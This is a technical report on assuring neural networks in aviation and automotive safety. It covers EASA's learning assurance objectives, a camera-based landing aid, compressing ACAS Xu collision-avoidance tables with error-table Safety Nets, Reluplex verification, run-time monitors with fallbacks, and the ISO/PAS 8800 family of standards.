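To get around this problem, EASA suggests either compressing the model, since a simpler model can have a tighter bound, or ignoring the model's complexity and deriving the bound from the test set. The second method works because the developers fix the model before they test it, so the bound has to cover only that model, not every model that training might have produced. Pai's sign detector, described earlier, used this kind of bound and needed only 26,393 images for a gap of 1.2 points. But the number of images grows with the square of the precision, so a gap a tenth as large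 would take about 2.6 million independent images.

If a model fails a test and the developers use the results to improve it, the test images are no longer independent of the model, and EASA warns that the developers may need a new set. Replacing the images can require another round of flights and labelling, so a company has good reason to test late and seldom.

Both kinds of bound also assume that the examples represent conditions in service. Assessing whether the data are complete and representative relies on expert judgement. If an applicant reports a gap of 1.2 points with 99.9% confidence, that figure holds only if the ODD and the sampling were right, and no formula gives a confidence level for that.

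### Stability, robustness and the choice of network

A network can also meet a bound on average error while failing consistently in one condition. If fog appears in 1% of the test images and the network gets all of them wrong, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. That is within the 1.2-point tolerance, but the component would be useless to a pilot in fog.

EASA deals with this partly through separate objectives for stability and robustness. Stability concerns small disturbances. The applicant has to analyse whether the learning algorithm gives similar results when some training examples change, labels contain errors or training starts from different random weights. The applicant then has to show that ordinary variations such as sensor noise do not destabilise the trained model's output anywhere in the operational design domain (ODD).

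Robustness tests check how the model behaves in adverse conditions. They include rare combinations at the edges of the operational design domain (ODD), such as snow or fog for a camera, and inputs from outside the ODD. They also include adversarial cases, which no requirement describes but which might cause unexpected behaviour. Developers can use an optimisation program to search for these cases and add the ones they find to the training data.

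EASA does not set a numerical threshold for either property. The applicant proposes acceptable levels before training and has to justify them for the particular use. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but says that so far they appear limited to local evaluations. In other words, engineers can prove that small changes to one particular image won't alter the result, but the proof doesn't extend to images in general. (Researchers have proved more about collision-avoidance networks, which have only a few numerical inputs.)

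The objectives do not prescribe or exclude any network architecture by name. The applicant must describe the architecture and justify the main choices, including the type of model and the learning algorithm. In principle, a large convolutional network (the usual design for images) and a small decision tree must meet the same objectives.

Several of the objectives are easier to meet with a simpler model. EASA advises that developers may choose one with somewhat larger errors, as long as it still meets the performance requirements, because it is usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. This is about as close as EASA comes in Issue 02 to recommending a loss of accuracy for the sake of assurance. EASA gives no figures for how much accuracy applicants have given up in this way, and some will have given up none.

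### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers train the model on a cluster of computers, and engineers then adapt it for the aircraft. They remove the parts used only for learning and convert the rest into a format that the aircraft's computer can run. They may also shrink the network by pruning weights or storing them with fewer digits. If such a change alters the model's behaviour, developers have to return to the learning stage of the W to verify the effects.

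Ordinary development assurance then applies to the program that runs the network. EASA expects existing software guidance to be largely sufficient, with additions on topics such as memory management. Its hardware guidance covers several kinds of programmable and custom chip but not graphics processors, which can execute instructions in an order and at a speed that are difficult to predict. A network that needs a graphics processor will therefore need new guidance. This gives developers another incentive to keep networks small, based on the hardware rather than on how well the network works.

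The second round of verification repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the version that will fly. The applicant must explain any difference from the earlier results. Because these tests are repeated, the applicant can sometimes rely mainly on tests of the final product and prove little about the tools used for training.

Finally, the applicant must check the verification itself, confirming that tests cover every requirement, that the test data span the whole ODD and that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and if each parameter has ten intervals, there are 2,800 combinations to cover, far fewer than the 100 million above. Testing only pairs makes the task feasible but limits the evidence. Pairwise coverage doesn't require testing three conditions together, so it could miss a network that handles low sun on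 a wet runway, and a steep approach in either condition, but fails when all three coincide.

The process also makes later changes laborious. In EASA's example, an operator wants to use a function approved for one airport at another. The developer can keep the network's architecture and the original data quality requirements, but has to collect and check data for the new conditions and repeat most of the training and verification.

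### A camera that guides landings

EASA tried out its objectives on several proposed systems, including a visual landing system that EASA and the FAA had each studied with its developer, Daedalean.

The system is for general aviation aircraft landing on hard runways, by day and in good visibility. It detects runways using a camera on the nose. Once the pilot has chosen one and begun the final descent, the system shows how far the aircraft is to the side of the correct path and how far above or below it. Radio-based instrument landing systems give similar guidance but need equipment on the ground. EASA classifies the system as AI Level 1A because it only displays information. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise its AI level and could make failures more severe.

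The neural network only finds the runway in the image and locates its corners. Conventional software prepares the images beforehand, and afterwards calculates the aircraft's position and smooths the results over successive frames. The network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. The operational design domain (ODD) covers at least eight parameters: altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast.

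People marked the four runway corners in every image. Others reviewed samples of the labels using a standard inspection procedure and compared them with independent data. The developers divided the images by runway and by landing, so the test would include runways the network had never seen. If they had shuffled the images at random, frames taken a fraction of a second apart could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and the network could have done well on the test by memorising runways. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase.

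The measures for runway detection are precision, the share of reported runways that are real, and recall, the share of real runways that the system reports. The measure for the box drawn around the runway is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to the total area they cover. If two equal boxes are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways by ten pixels, they share 90/110 of that total area, so the distance is about 0.18. Pilots care about errors in the guidance rather than in the boxes, so the developers also worked out how errors in the network's output would affect the calculated position. The requirements limit errors over sequences of frames, and the flight tests compared the system's output with satellite positioning and, where available, an instrument landing system.

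The system switches off its guidance when an image looks unlike the training data or when its estimated uncertainty is high. A stricter threshold would make the displayed guidance more reliable but less often available. Losing the guidance matters little in good visibility, because the pilot can look out of the window. It would be serious in fog, but the system's operational design domain excludes fog. The cockpit display also shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so the pilot can check whether the marks are in the right place.

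EASA concludes that the approach can fully satisfy its objectives for trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance and explainability, without an extra layer of protection. This is a judgement about what a finished project could do, because the exercise itself left a good deal undone:

- The developers did not write out the full set of requirements, which EASA says would be central to a real assessment.
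- The flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware, including graphics processors, so the second half of the W remained largely a plan.
- For stability and robustness, EASA points to maps of the image regions that influenced the network and to the study of how errors spread. Neither is a systematic test in adverse conditions.
- EASA reports no error rates, so readers can't tell how the network performed against any target.

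EASA assumes that the system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, which usually call for assurance level B. Issue 02 doesn't allow learned items at that level, and EASA doesn't explain in the use case how the two fit together. A full safety assessment might assign the network a lower level. Otherwise, EASA's worked example describes a component that isn't allowed under its own guidance.

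### The joint standard and its dates

SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, and its 2021 review found a gap in existing standards, which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarises. Besides the loss of traceability described earlier, the review also found that the standards assume people create a design for other people to read and audit, which a training algorithm does not do.

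The committee confines the new methods to one part of the system. ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, and treats it as a single entity for assurance. Everything outside the constituent stays under the existing standards, including DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. The constituent can contain several complete items, such as one program that prepares images and another that runs the network, or it can be part of a larger item that also holds conventional software. Keeping the constituent small limits how much work falls under the new and less familiar rules.

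Like EASA, the committee starts from a conventional hazard assessment and adjusts the objectives to the severity of a failure. The first edition does not cover security or human factors. The committee calls its approach performance-based and says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" here must mean meeting a stated threshold, so a network that misses one sign in ten images can still be correct if the requirement allows it.

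The dates have slipped repeatedly. The committee intended to finish its first report within six months and published it in 2021. SAE's first ballot on the standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

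The committee had planned to publish worked examples for the standard in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 30 June 2027 for both the examples and a study of reinforcement learning. Even if the standard appears on time, manufacturers may have to apply it for six months without the examples. Companies that have waited for the standard have lost time, though 1,800 comments suggest that the delay also reflects real disagreement or unclear drafting. Applicants would have had to sort these problems out themselves if the standard had been rushed.

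### Meeting the existing standards with small networks

Some researchers have tried to do without a new standard. Dmitriev and colleagues did so at Level D, as described earlier. *Runway Sign Classifier* does the same at Level C for a similar component, which finds and reads airport signs in camera images.

The system's designers use two dissimilar networks for the same task and add extra controls on the data. Aviation has long used this kind of redundancy. If the two networks differ enough, they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, and a disagreement between them exposes an error that would have gone undetected with a single network.

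Suppose two networks each miss 10% of signs, independently of each other. A system that reports a sign only when both networks detect it misses 19%. A system that reports a sign when either network detects it misses only 1%, but it also passes on the false alarms of both. The designer has to choose which kind of error to reduce, and either choice means paying for a second network and the computing power to run it. Independence is doubtful here too, since two networks trained on similar images may both fail on a sign half covered by snow.

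The demonstration is possible because the networks are frozen, the task is narrow, and a failure can be no worse than major. A strict reader of DO-178C might still require structural coverage, which the designers left out, or an agreed substitute. In Europe, EASA does not currently allow applicants to develop two networks inside a constituent to a lower level on the grounds that each backs up the other.

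Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser is closer to ordinary practice because the company worked through the questions with the FAA. Both sign-reading projects are research exercises in which the engineers assessed their own compliance. A certification authority might interpret the same objectives more strictly.

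## Lookup tables and run-time monitors around neural networks

A developer who can't show that a network is always right can still use it if something else deals with its mistakes. Aviation engineers have worked out two ways to do this. They can store the correct answer for every input the network gets wrong, or monitor the system in operation and switch to a simpler controller when it gets close to danger.

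### Why collision avoidance needs so much memory

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which follows fixed rules and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA has been developing a successor, ACAS X, since 2008, partly to reduce unnecessary alerts. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns.

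The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities and each outcome has a numerical penalty. Before any flight, a computer calculates the expected penalty of every possible advisory in every situation and stores the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

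The tables are large because they cover so many situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the tables that ACAS Xu uses for turns. They allow 41 values for the distance between the aircraft, 39 for each of two angles, 12 for each aircraft's speed and 10 for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which makes 89.8 million combinations. Each combination has a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each previous advisory has its own table, so the system needs five tables of 944 MB, or about 4.7 GB in total. Doubling the number of values for all six quantities would make the tables 64 times as large.

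The latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). That isn't enough for even one of the five lookup tables, although the designers have already reduced them from calculations that filled hundreds of gigabytes.

The standardised system nevertheless uses lookup tables. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) refers readers elsewhere for the process of "optimizing the lookup tables", and FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa chooses its advisories with a numeric lookup table. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. EU rules now accept ACAS Xa as an alternative to the older system on aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes. The neural networks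 described below are research prototypes.

### What a network saves and where it goes wrong

A network can replace the table by calculating approximate scores when the system needs them. The best-known version uses 45 small networks, each for one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each network takes up 53 kB and all 45 take up 2.4 MB, about 1/2,000 of the space the tables need.

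However, the errors are concentrated in situations that require a turn, where they matter most. Boniol and colleagues ran five of the networks on the situations in the original tables. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that require a turn. The overall average is high because most situations require no turn. Some of the mismatches are probably minor, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one. The networks also come from an early prototype, so later changes to the tables could explain part of the gap.

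A single wrong advisory doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the system issues a new one every second. Engineers therefore also have to study whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the geometry for the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this by working backwards from dangerous states, and found that the compressed version was unsafe.

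### Storing the exceptions

A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a table of its errors. The developers run the finished network on every situation in the original table and save the correct advisory wherever the network gives a different one. In flight, a check module looks up the current situation in the error table. The system returns the stored advisory if there is one and otherwise runs the network. The combination matches the original table in every situation that table lists, even if the network is badly trained, but a worse network needs a larger error table.

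Contrary to usual machine learning practice, the developers use the complete table for both training and testing, because the network's purpose is to memorise it.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises turns and assumes both aircraft fly at a fixed 200 feet per second, while VCAS advises climbs and descents. The team tested networks with two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 nodes per layer, and three different activation functions (the formulas that nodes apply to their inputs). They trained every combination five times.

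Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best, and wider layers mainly made the results less consistent. The simplest activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. It performed better than two newer functions. Training the networks to pick the best advisory also worked better than training them to reproduce all the scores.

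| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 nodes | 5 layers of 100 nodes |
| Situations in the original tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

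Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS on a powerful workstation. The finished systems produced an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on the same machine.

The total size follows a simple formula:

total = network size + (1 − a) · n · b

Here a is the network's agreement rate, n is the number of situations and b is the number of bytes per stored exception. For VCAS, 2.23% of 36.5 million situations is about 814,000 exceptions. At roughly 280 bytes each, they take up 217 MiB, close to the measured 221 MiB. One more percentage point of agreement would save about 97 MiB, so a somewhat larger network would save far more space than it added if it were that much more accurate. A plainer file format would save even more. At 17 bytes per exception, the formula gives a total of about 15 MiB, while Christensen and colleagues estimate 20 MiB.

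They compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. This comparison is too generous because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X does. A plain table that stored only the best advisory, at one byte per situation, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Net for each. The compact format would probably make the VCAS Safety Net smaller than its plain table, but the HCAS networks are larger than the HCAS table even without any exceptions.

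The experiment shows that a Safety Net can be exact, but not that it saves memory on these two systems. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of that system covers about 1.2 billion situations, so a plain table for one part would take 1.2 GB. They expect a production Safety Net to be considerably larger than theirs, and these results don't show whether it would fit in memory.

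### Agreement at points and agreement over regions

The guarantee for HCAS and VCAS covers only the situations in the tables. HCAS has entries for distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet but none in between, so the system treats an aircraft 45,000 feet away as if it were at 48,000. Its angles come in steps of nine degrees, so at 21,000 feet, rounding by half a step shifts the other aircraft's assumed position about 1,650 feet sideways. The distance entries are much closer together at short range, with steps of 25 feet for the first 100 feet.

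According to Christensen and colleagues, the original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries instead of rounding. If so, a Safety Net can match every entry in the table and still give a different advisory from the original system in between. (Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry, in which case the difference disappears.)

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposed rounding the inputs to a collision-avoidance network before they reach it, while keeping all the table's grid points. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so engineers can check every one.

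Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, aimed for a stronger guarantee. They divided the range of inputs into boxes with grid points at the corners and used formal verification to check that every advisory the network could give inside a box was one the table could also give there. A fast program that overestimates the network's range of outputs settled the easy boxes, and slower, more precise programs checked the rest. Any box that the programs could not confirm went into the Safety Net. The guarantee therefore also covers distances and angles between the grid points.

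To make the check manageable, the team fixed the speed of both aircraft and considered only encounters with no vertical separation left. This reduced the check to 304,000 boxes, which still took the slower programs two to three days. Checking all five inputs would have required about 36.8 billion boxes.

Their two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Christensen and colleagues got higher rates, but they used different systems and grids, so the newer networks aren't necessarily better. The older study's memory savings are also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues report that its networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, plus 162 kB and 39 kB for exceptions, whereas Boniol and colleagues cite a total of at least 65 MB. The team did not release enough detail for others to reproduce its system.

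### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, one of the slower programs, to prove properties of networks made of ReLU nodes. Earlier evaluations of ACAS X had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the rule of thumb from the first section would give an upper bound of two failures per million encounters. Reluplex can rule out a given mistake for every input in a stated range, including those between grid points.

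Suppose engineers want to prove that a network never gives "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. They describe the network and the range of inputs as equations and limits, add the requirement that the output *is* "clear of conflict", and use Reluplex to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample that the engineers can inspect, and if no solution exists, the property is proved.

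The search is hard because each ReLU node can be either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex algorithm solves quickly. But a network with 300 nodes has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of node states. It lets nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It considers a node's two states separately only if five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues often found that doing this for about a tenth of the nodes was enough to settle the rest.

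They tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks:

- Two properties say that a network never gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested.
- Another limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It held for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four. The work took about 110 hours.
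- A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory in similar conditions, failed for 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.
- The remaining six properties each concerned one network. Four held, one failed and one ran out of time. One of the successful proofs took 50 hours.

These networks were about ten times larger than any previously verified in this way, but they were still tiny. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly, and the worst-case effort roughly doubles with every extra node. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not fully guarantee the results. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind for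 images. Even a much faster program couldn't prove that a network recognises runways, because engineers still have no formula for that property.

Even for collision avoidance, ten properties are far from a full specification. A network could satisfy all ten and still turn the wrong way in a situation none of them covers. A Safety Net avoids this problem by using the entire table as the specification.

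### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without machine learning, using binary decision diagrams. These process the input one digit at a time and merge any branches that lead to the same answers. Many branches merge because neighbouring situations usually need the same advisory. The diagrams match the original advisory in every situation and take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or 11.9 MB for all five, compared with about 90 MB per table for a plain list of advisories at one byte each.

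The diagrams are also faster than a network, averaging 3 to 7 microseconds per decision on four small embedded computers, compared with 72 to 514. Engineers can also check a property directly across a whole table. Reluplex found that a network violated a property governing which advisories may follow a weak left turn, but that property holds throughout the corresponding table. Compressing the table into a network may have introduced the error, although the failing input could also lie between the table's grid points.

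The diagrams store only the best advisory and drop the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to choose an advisory when several aircraft are nearby, so the diagrams work only for encounters with one other aircraft. The networks in HCAS and VCAS also learned only the best advisory, so they presumably have the same limitation.

For encounters with a single aircraft, a developer can use the diagrams to get exact answers without a learned component, so EASA's limits on learned components would not apply. The diagrams take 12 MB, which is about five times as much memory as the 45 uncorrected networks but well within what a modern flight computer can hold.

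Matching the table exactly has a less obvious drawback. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies smoothly instead of jumping between grid points. A Safety Net treats every departure from the table as an error, including any improvement. This makes sense for certification, since regulators have accepted the tables and not the network's outputs, but it leaves a smaller file as the network's only benefit.

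Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net automatically meets several of the learning assurance objectives in EASA's W-shaped process. The clearest case is the objective on generalisation. The applicant doesn't need a statistical bound on errors on new data if the system has already encountered every input it can receive and has the right answer for each. This argument is sound for a system that rounds its inputs. But the system still might not be approved, because EASA also excludes learned items at the two highest assurance levels, and a wrong advisory from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic.

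### When to switch to a fallback

No one can build a table of exceptions for a network that works from a camera. A small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and there is no master table of correct answers to check the network against. Engineers can instead limit the effects of the network's mistakes.

In run-time assurance, a learned controller operates the vehicle while a monitor watches it and can hand control to a simpler fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a design in which a neural network steers an autonomous aircraft to join a crewed one in formation. The monitor tracks both aircraft and the network's commands, and intervenes to prevent a collision or to keep the autonomous aircraft inside its permitted area. On test flights, a safety pilot on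 board can also take over.

Before the vehicle carries out a command from the network, the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. It allows the command only if that state is in R, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in R. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the network, but they must prove that the fallback works from every state in R and that the monitor's predictions are accurate enough.

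Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and the monitor's fallback is to brake. If the monitor makes a decision every second and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, the aircraft travels up to 10 metres before the next decision and another 25 while stopping, so the monitor must step in at 35 metres. If the taxiway might be wet and the engineers can count on only half the braking, the distance rises to 60 metres. Engineers call a monitored system like this conservative because, even on a dry day, the monitor brakes before a network that could have steered around the obstacle from 40 metres away is able to do so.

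### The price of false alarms

Some monitors check the vehicle's position, as in this example. Others, like the one in the previous section's landing system, check the network itself by looking for unfamiliar images or uncertain outputs. Any monitor that relies on imperfect signs of trouble will sometimes switch when nothing is wrong.

Let p be the chance of a dangerous network fault on one flight, d the chance that the monitor detects the fault, and f the chance of a false alarm on a flight without one. Then:

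- the chance of a switch to the fallback is p·d + (1 − p)·f
- the chance of an undetected fault is p·(1 − d)

Suppose the network has a dangerous fault on one flight in a thousand. Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, but this usually causes more false alarms. Three illustrative settings give these results:

| Setting | Faults detected | False alarms | Flights that switch to the fallback | Switches that were unnecessary | Undetected faults per million flights |
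|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% | 100 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% | 10 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 5.1% | 98% | 1 |

The strict setting misses a hundredth as many faults as the lenient one, but it disables the learned function on about one flight in 20. If the function stays off until landing and alarms come halfway through the flight on average, it is unavailable for about 2.5% of flying time. Almost all of that lost time comes from false alarms, so reducing it substantially would require a better monitor rather than a more reliable network.

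If the fallback itself fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, the medium setting adds 11 dangerous failures per million flights to the 10 undetected faults, for a total of 21. The strict setting adds 51 to the 1 undetected fault, for a total of 52. The more sensitive monitor then makes flying more dangerous, because it switches to an unreliable fallback more often. If the fallback fails dangerously only once in 10,000 uses, the totals are about 11 and 6, and the strict setting is safer.

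All these figures assume that the monitor and the network fail independently, which is doubtful if they share a camera.

### Monitoring a taxiing aircraft

Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it is off course. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft back. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers, and its dense layers use a curved activation function instead of ReLU. Reluplex handles ReLU nodes, so it couldn't verify this network directly even if someone could specify the right answer for every image.

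Boeing required TaxiNet, a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers at Berkeley tested this in a flight simulator. They let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds per run, varying conditions such as the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction between runs. At first, the researchers had to look for weaknesses without knowing what images the network had been trained on, because Boeing had not described them. Developers can use such tests to find conditions the network handles badly before training a better version, but the tests can't cover every condition.

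*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) added a run-time guard to TaxiNet. While the network processes an image, the guard checks rules that the researchers extracted from the network. If the guard rejects a set number of images in a row, the system aborts taxiing.

The researchers modelled the aircraft, the controller and the network as a Markov chain, in which the system moves from one position to the next with fixed probabilities. They measured how often the network confused one position with another, with and without the guard, and built a model for each case. The program PRISM then calculated the probability of various outcomes over a given number of steps, including the probability that the guarded aircraft would abort. This abort probability is the loss of availability from the formulas above, calculated for a particular design.

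The study concluded that the method is feasible for a complex network because engineers need only the frequencies of the network's errors, not a mathematical description of every possible image. PRISM's calculations are exact for the model, but the guarantee is still statistical because those frequencies come from a sample of images.

The chance of a needless abort depends heavily on how many rejections in a row trigger one. Suppose the guard wrongly rejects 5% of images, independently of each other, and taxiing takes 300 images. If one rejection is enough, an abort is almost certain. Requiring three in a row lowers the chance to about 3.5%, and requiring five lowers it to about 0.01%. But at ten images a second and 10 metres per second, waiting for five images means rolling five metres without trustworthy guidance. Glare also tends to last for many images, so aborts would be more common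 in practice than this calculation suggests.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance neural network with a run-time monitor. Unlike a Safety Net, this kind of monitor can accept a sensible advisory that differs from the lookup table.

### Rule-based safety layers in cars

A carmaker can apply the same principle by pairing a learned driving system with a safety layer of hand-written rules. The learned system proposes a path and a speed, and the safety layer checks them against limits such as a minimum distance to the car in front. If a proposal violates a limit, the layer brakes or substitutes a safer path. ISO 26262 gives manufacturers another reason to consider this design, because it allows them to divide some safety requirements between independent parts.

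The safety layer's limits have to allow for unfavourable conditions. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safety layer takes half a second to react, and the car in front might brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. If the following car can count on braking at 6, it needs a gap of 34 metres (15 for its reaction distance plus 75 for its braking distance, minus 56 for the other car's braking distance). If it can count on only 4, perhaps because of rain, the gap grows to 71 metres. Other drivers will often move into a gap that long, and each time the safety layer has to slow the car down again, so the car gives up speed and smoothness to stay safe in a situation that rarely happens.

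A safe fallback is also harder to find on a road than on a taxiway. An aircraft that stops on a taxiway causes a delay, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The fallback may have to steer to the hard shoulder, which requires detecting lane markings and other vehicles. It then needs much of the perception that the manufacturer used a learned system to provide. If both systems rely on the same learned perception, they can fail together, and the rules then check the proposed path against incorrect information about the road.

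### What each method requires

A Safety Net uses memory to keep its system always available. The stored table supplies an answer whenever the network can't. But this works only if someone already has a complete specification and can list every input. Few tasks meet both conditions, and for those that do, ordinary compression may work just as well.

A monitor requires much less knowledge of the right answer. Engineers need to define the states to avoid, reliably measure how close the vehicle is to them, and provide a fallback that can always keep it out of them. The network can then perform far better than the fallback as long as it stays within the limits. But the monitor sometimes makes the function unavailable and often makes the vehicle more cautious than it needs to be.

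Some functions don't meet the requirements for either a lookup table or a run-time monitor. For example, a network that interprets the only sensor able to detect an obstacle has no table of correct answers and no independent source for a monitor to use. The manufacturer then has to add another sensor, restrict the operating conditions or leave the function out.

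## Automotive safety standards for learned components

Carmakers have to make similar choices about learned components, but no authority has set a limit for them like EASA's. They rely instead on standards from industry committees, which describe how to assess a component but mostly let the manufacturer decide how good it has to be.

### How the standards divide the work

The table shows what each of the main standards covers, using the example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

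| Standard | Subject | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A bug stops the braking command from reaching the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but not well enough | The camera can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | The training images include too few pedestrians at night |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems as a whole | The car has no safe way to stop if the camera fails |
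| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The manufacturer has no evidence for its claim that the car detects children |

ISO 26262 takes a function's specification as given and addresses departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives the car in certain conditions while the driver looks away. The paper points out that ISO 26262 covers potholes only if the specification already requires the car to adapt to them. Engineers following the standard are also expected to correct every error they find, which isn't possible with perception. If a car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres, accurate to one metre, enough testing will always turn up a failure.

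ISO 21448 calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies. Engineers look for the situations that expose them, improve the system, and keep watching for new situations after the car goes on sale.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and concentrates on machine learning. It also covers learned components that don't sense the outside world. ISO 21448 doesn't cover an engine controller that uses AI, for example, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

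ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to other standards. One of these, ISO/TS 5083, has an annex on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The annex connects the learned component to the rest of the vehicle but doesn't much change what the component's developers have to do.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The manufacturer chooses the tests and the acceptance criteria, but an independent assessor must evaluate the case.

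All five standards are voluntary. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Lindland, 2025), a practitioner's account in the trade press, reports that NHTSA's policies favour ISO 26262 but that nobody enforces them. Commercial pressure may matter more, since carmakers' contracts can require suppliers to follow a standard. In Europe, approval depends on UN regulations, and the one on automated lane keeping requires auditors of a manufacturer's safety work to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

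American courts generally accept compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. The principle goes back at least to a 1932 ruling about tugboats without radios, which held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. No published judgment appears to depend on ISO/PAS 8800, which is only two years old.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

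The developers first derive safety requirements for the AI element from the analysis of the whole vehicle. If the element meets them only in some conditions, the developers must report this so that the vehicle's designers can compensate. They also plan how to collect, check and maintain the data, and analyse how gaps in it could make the element unsafe.

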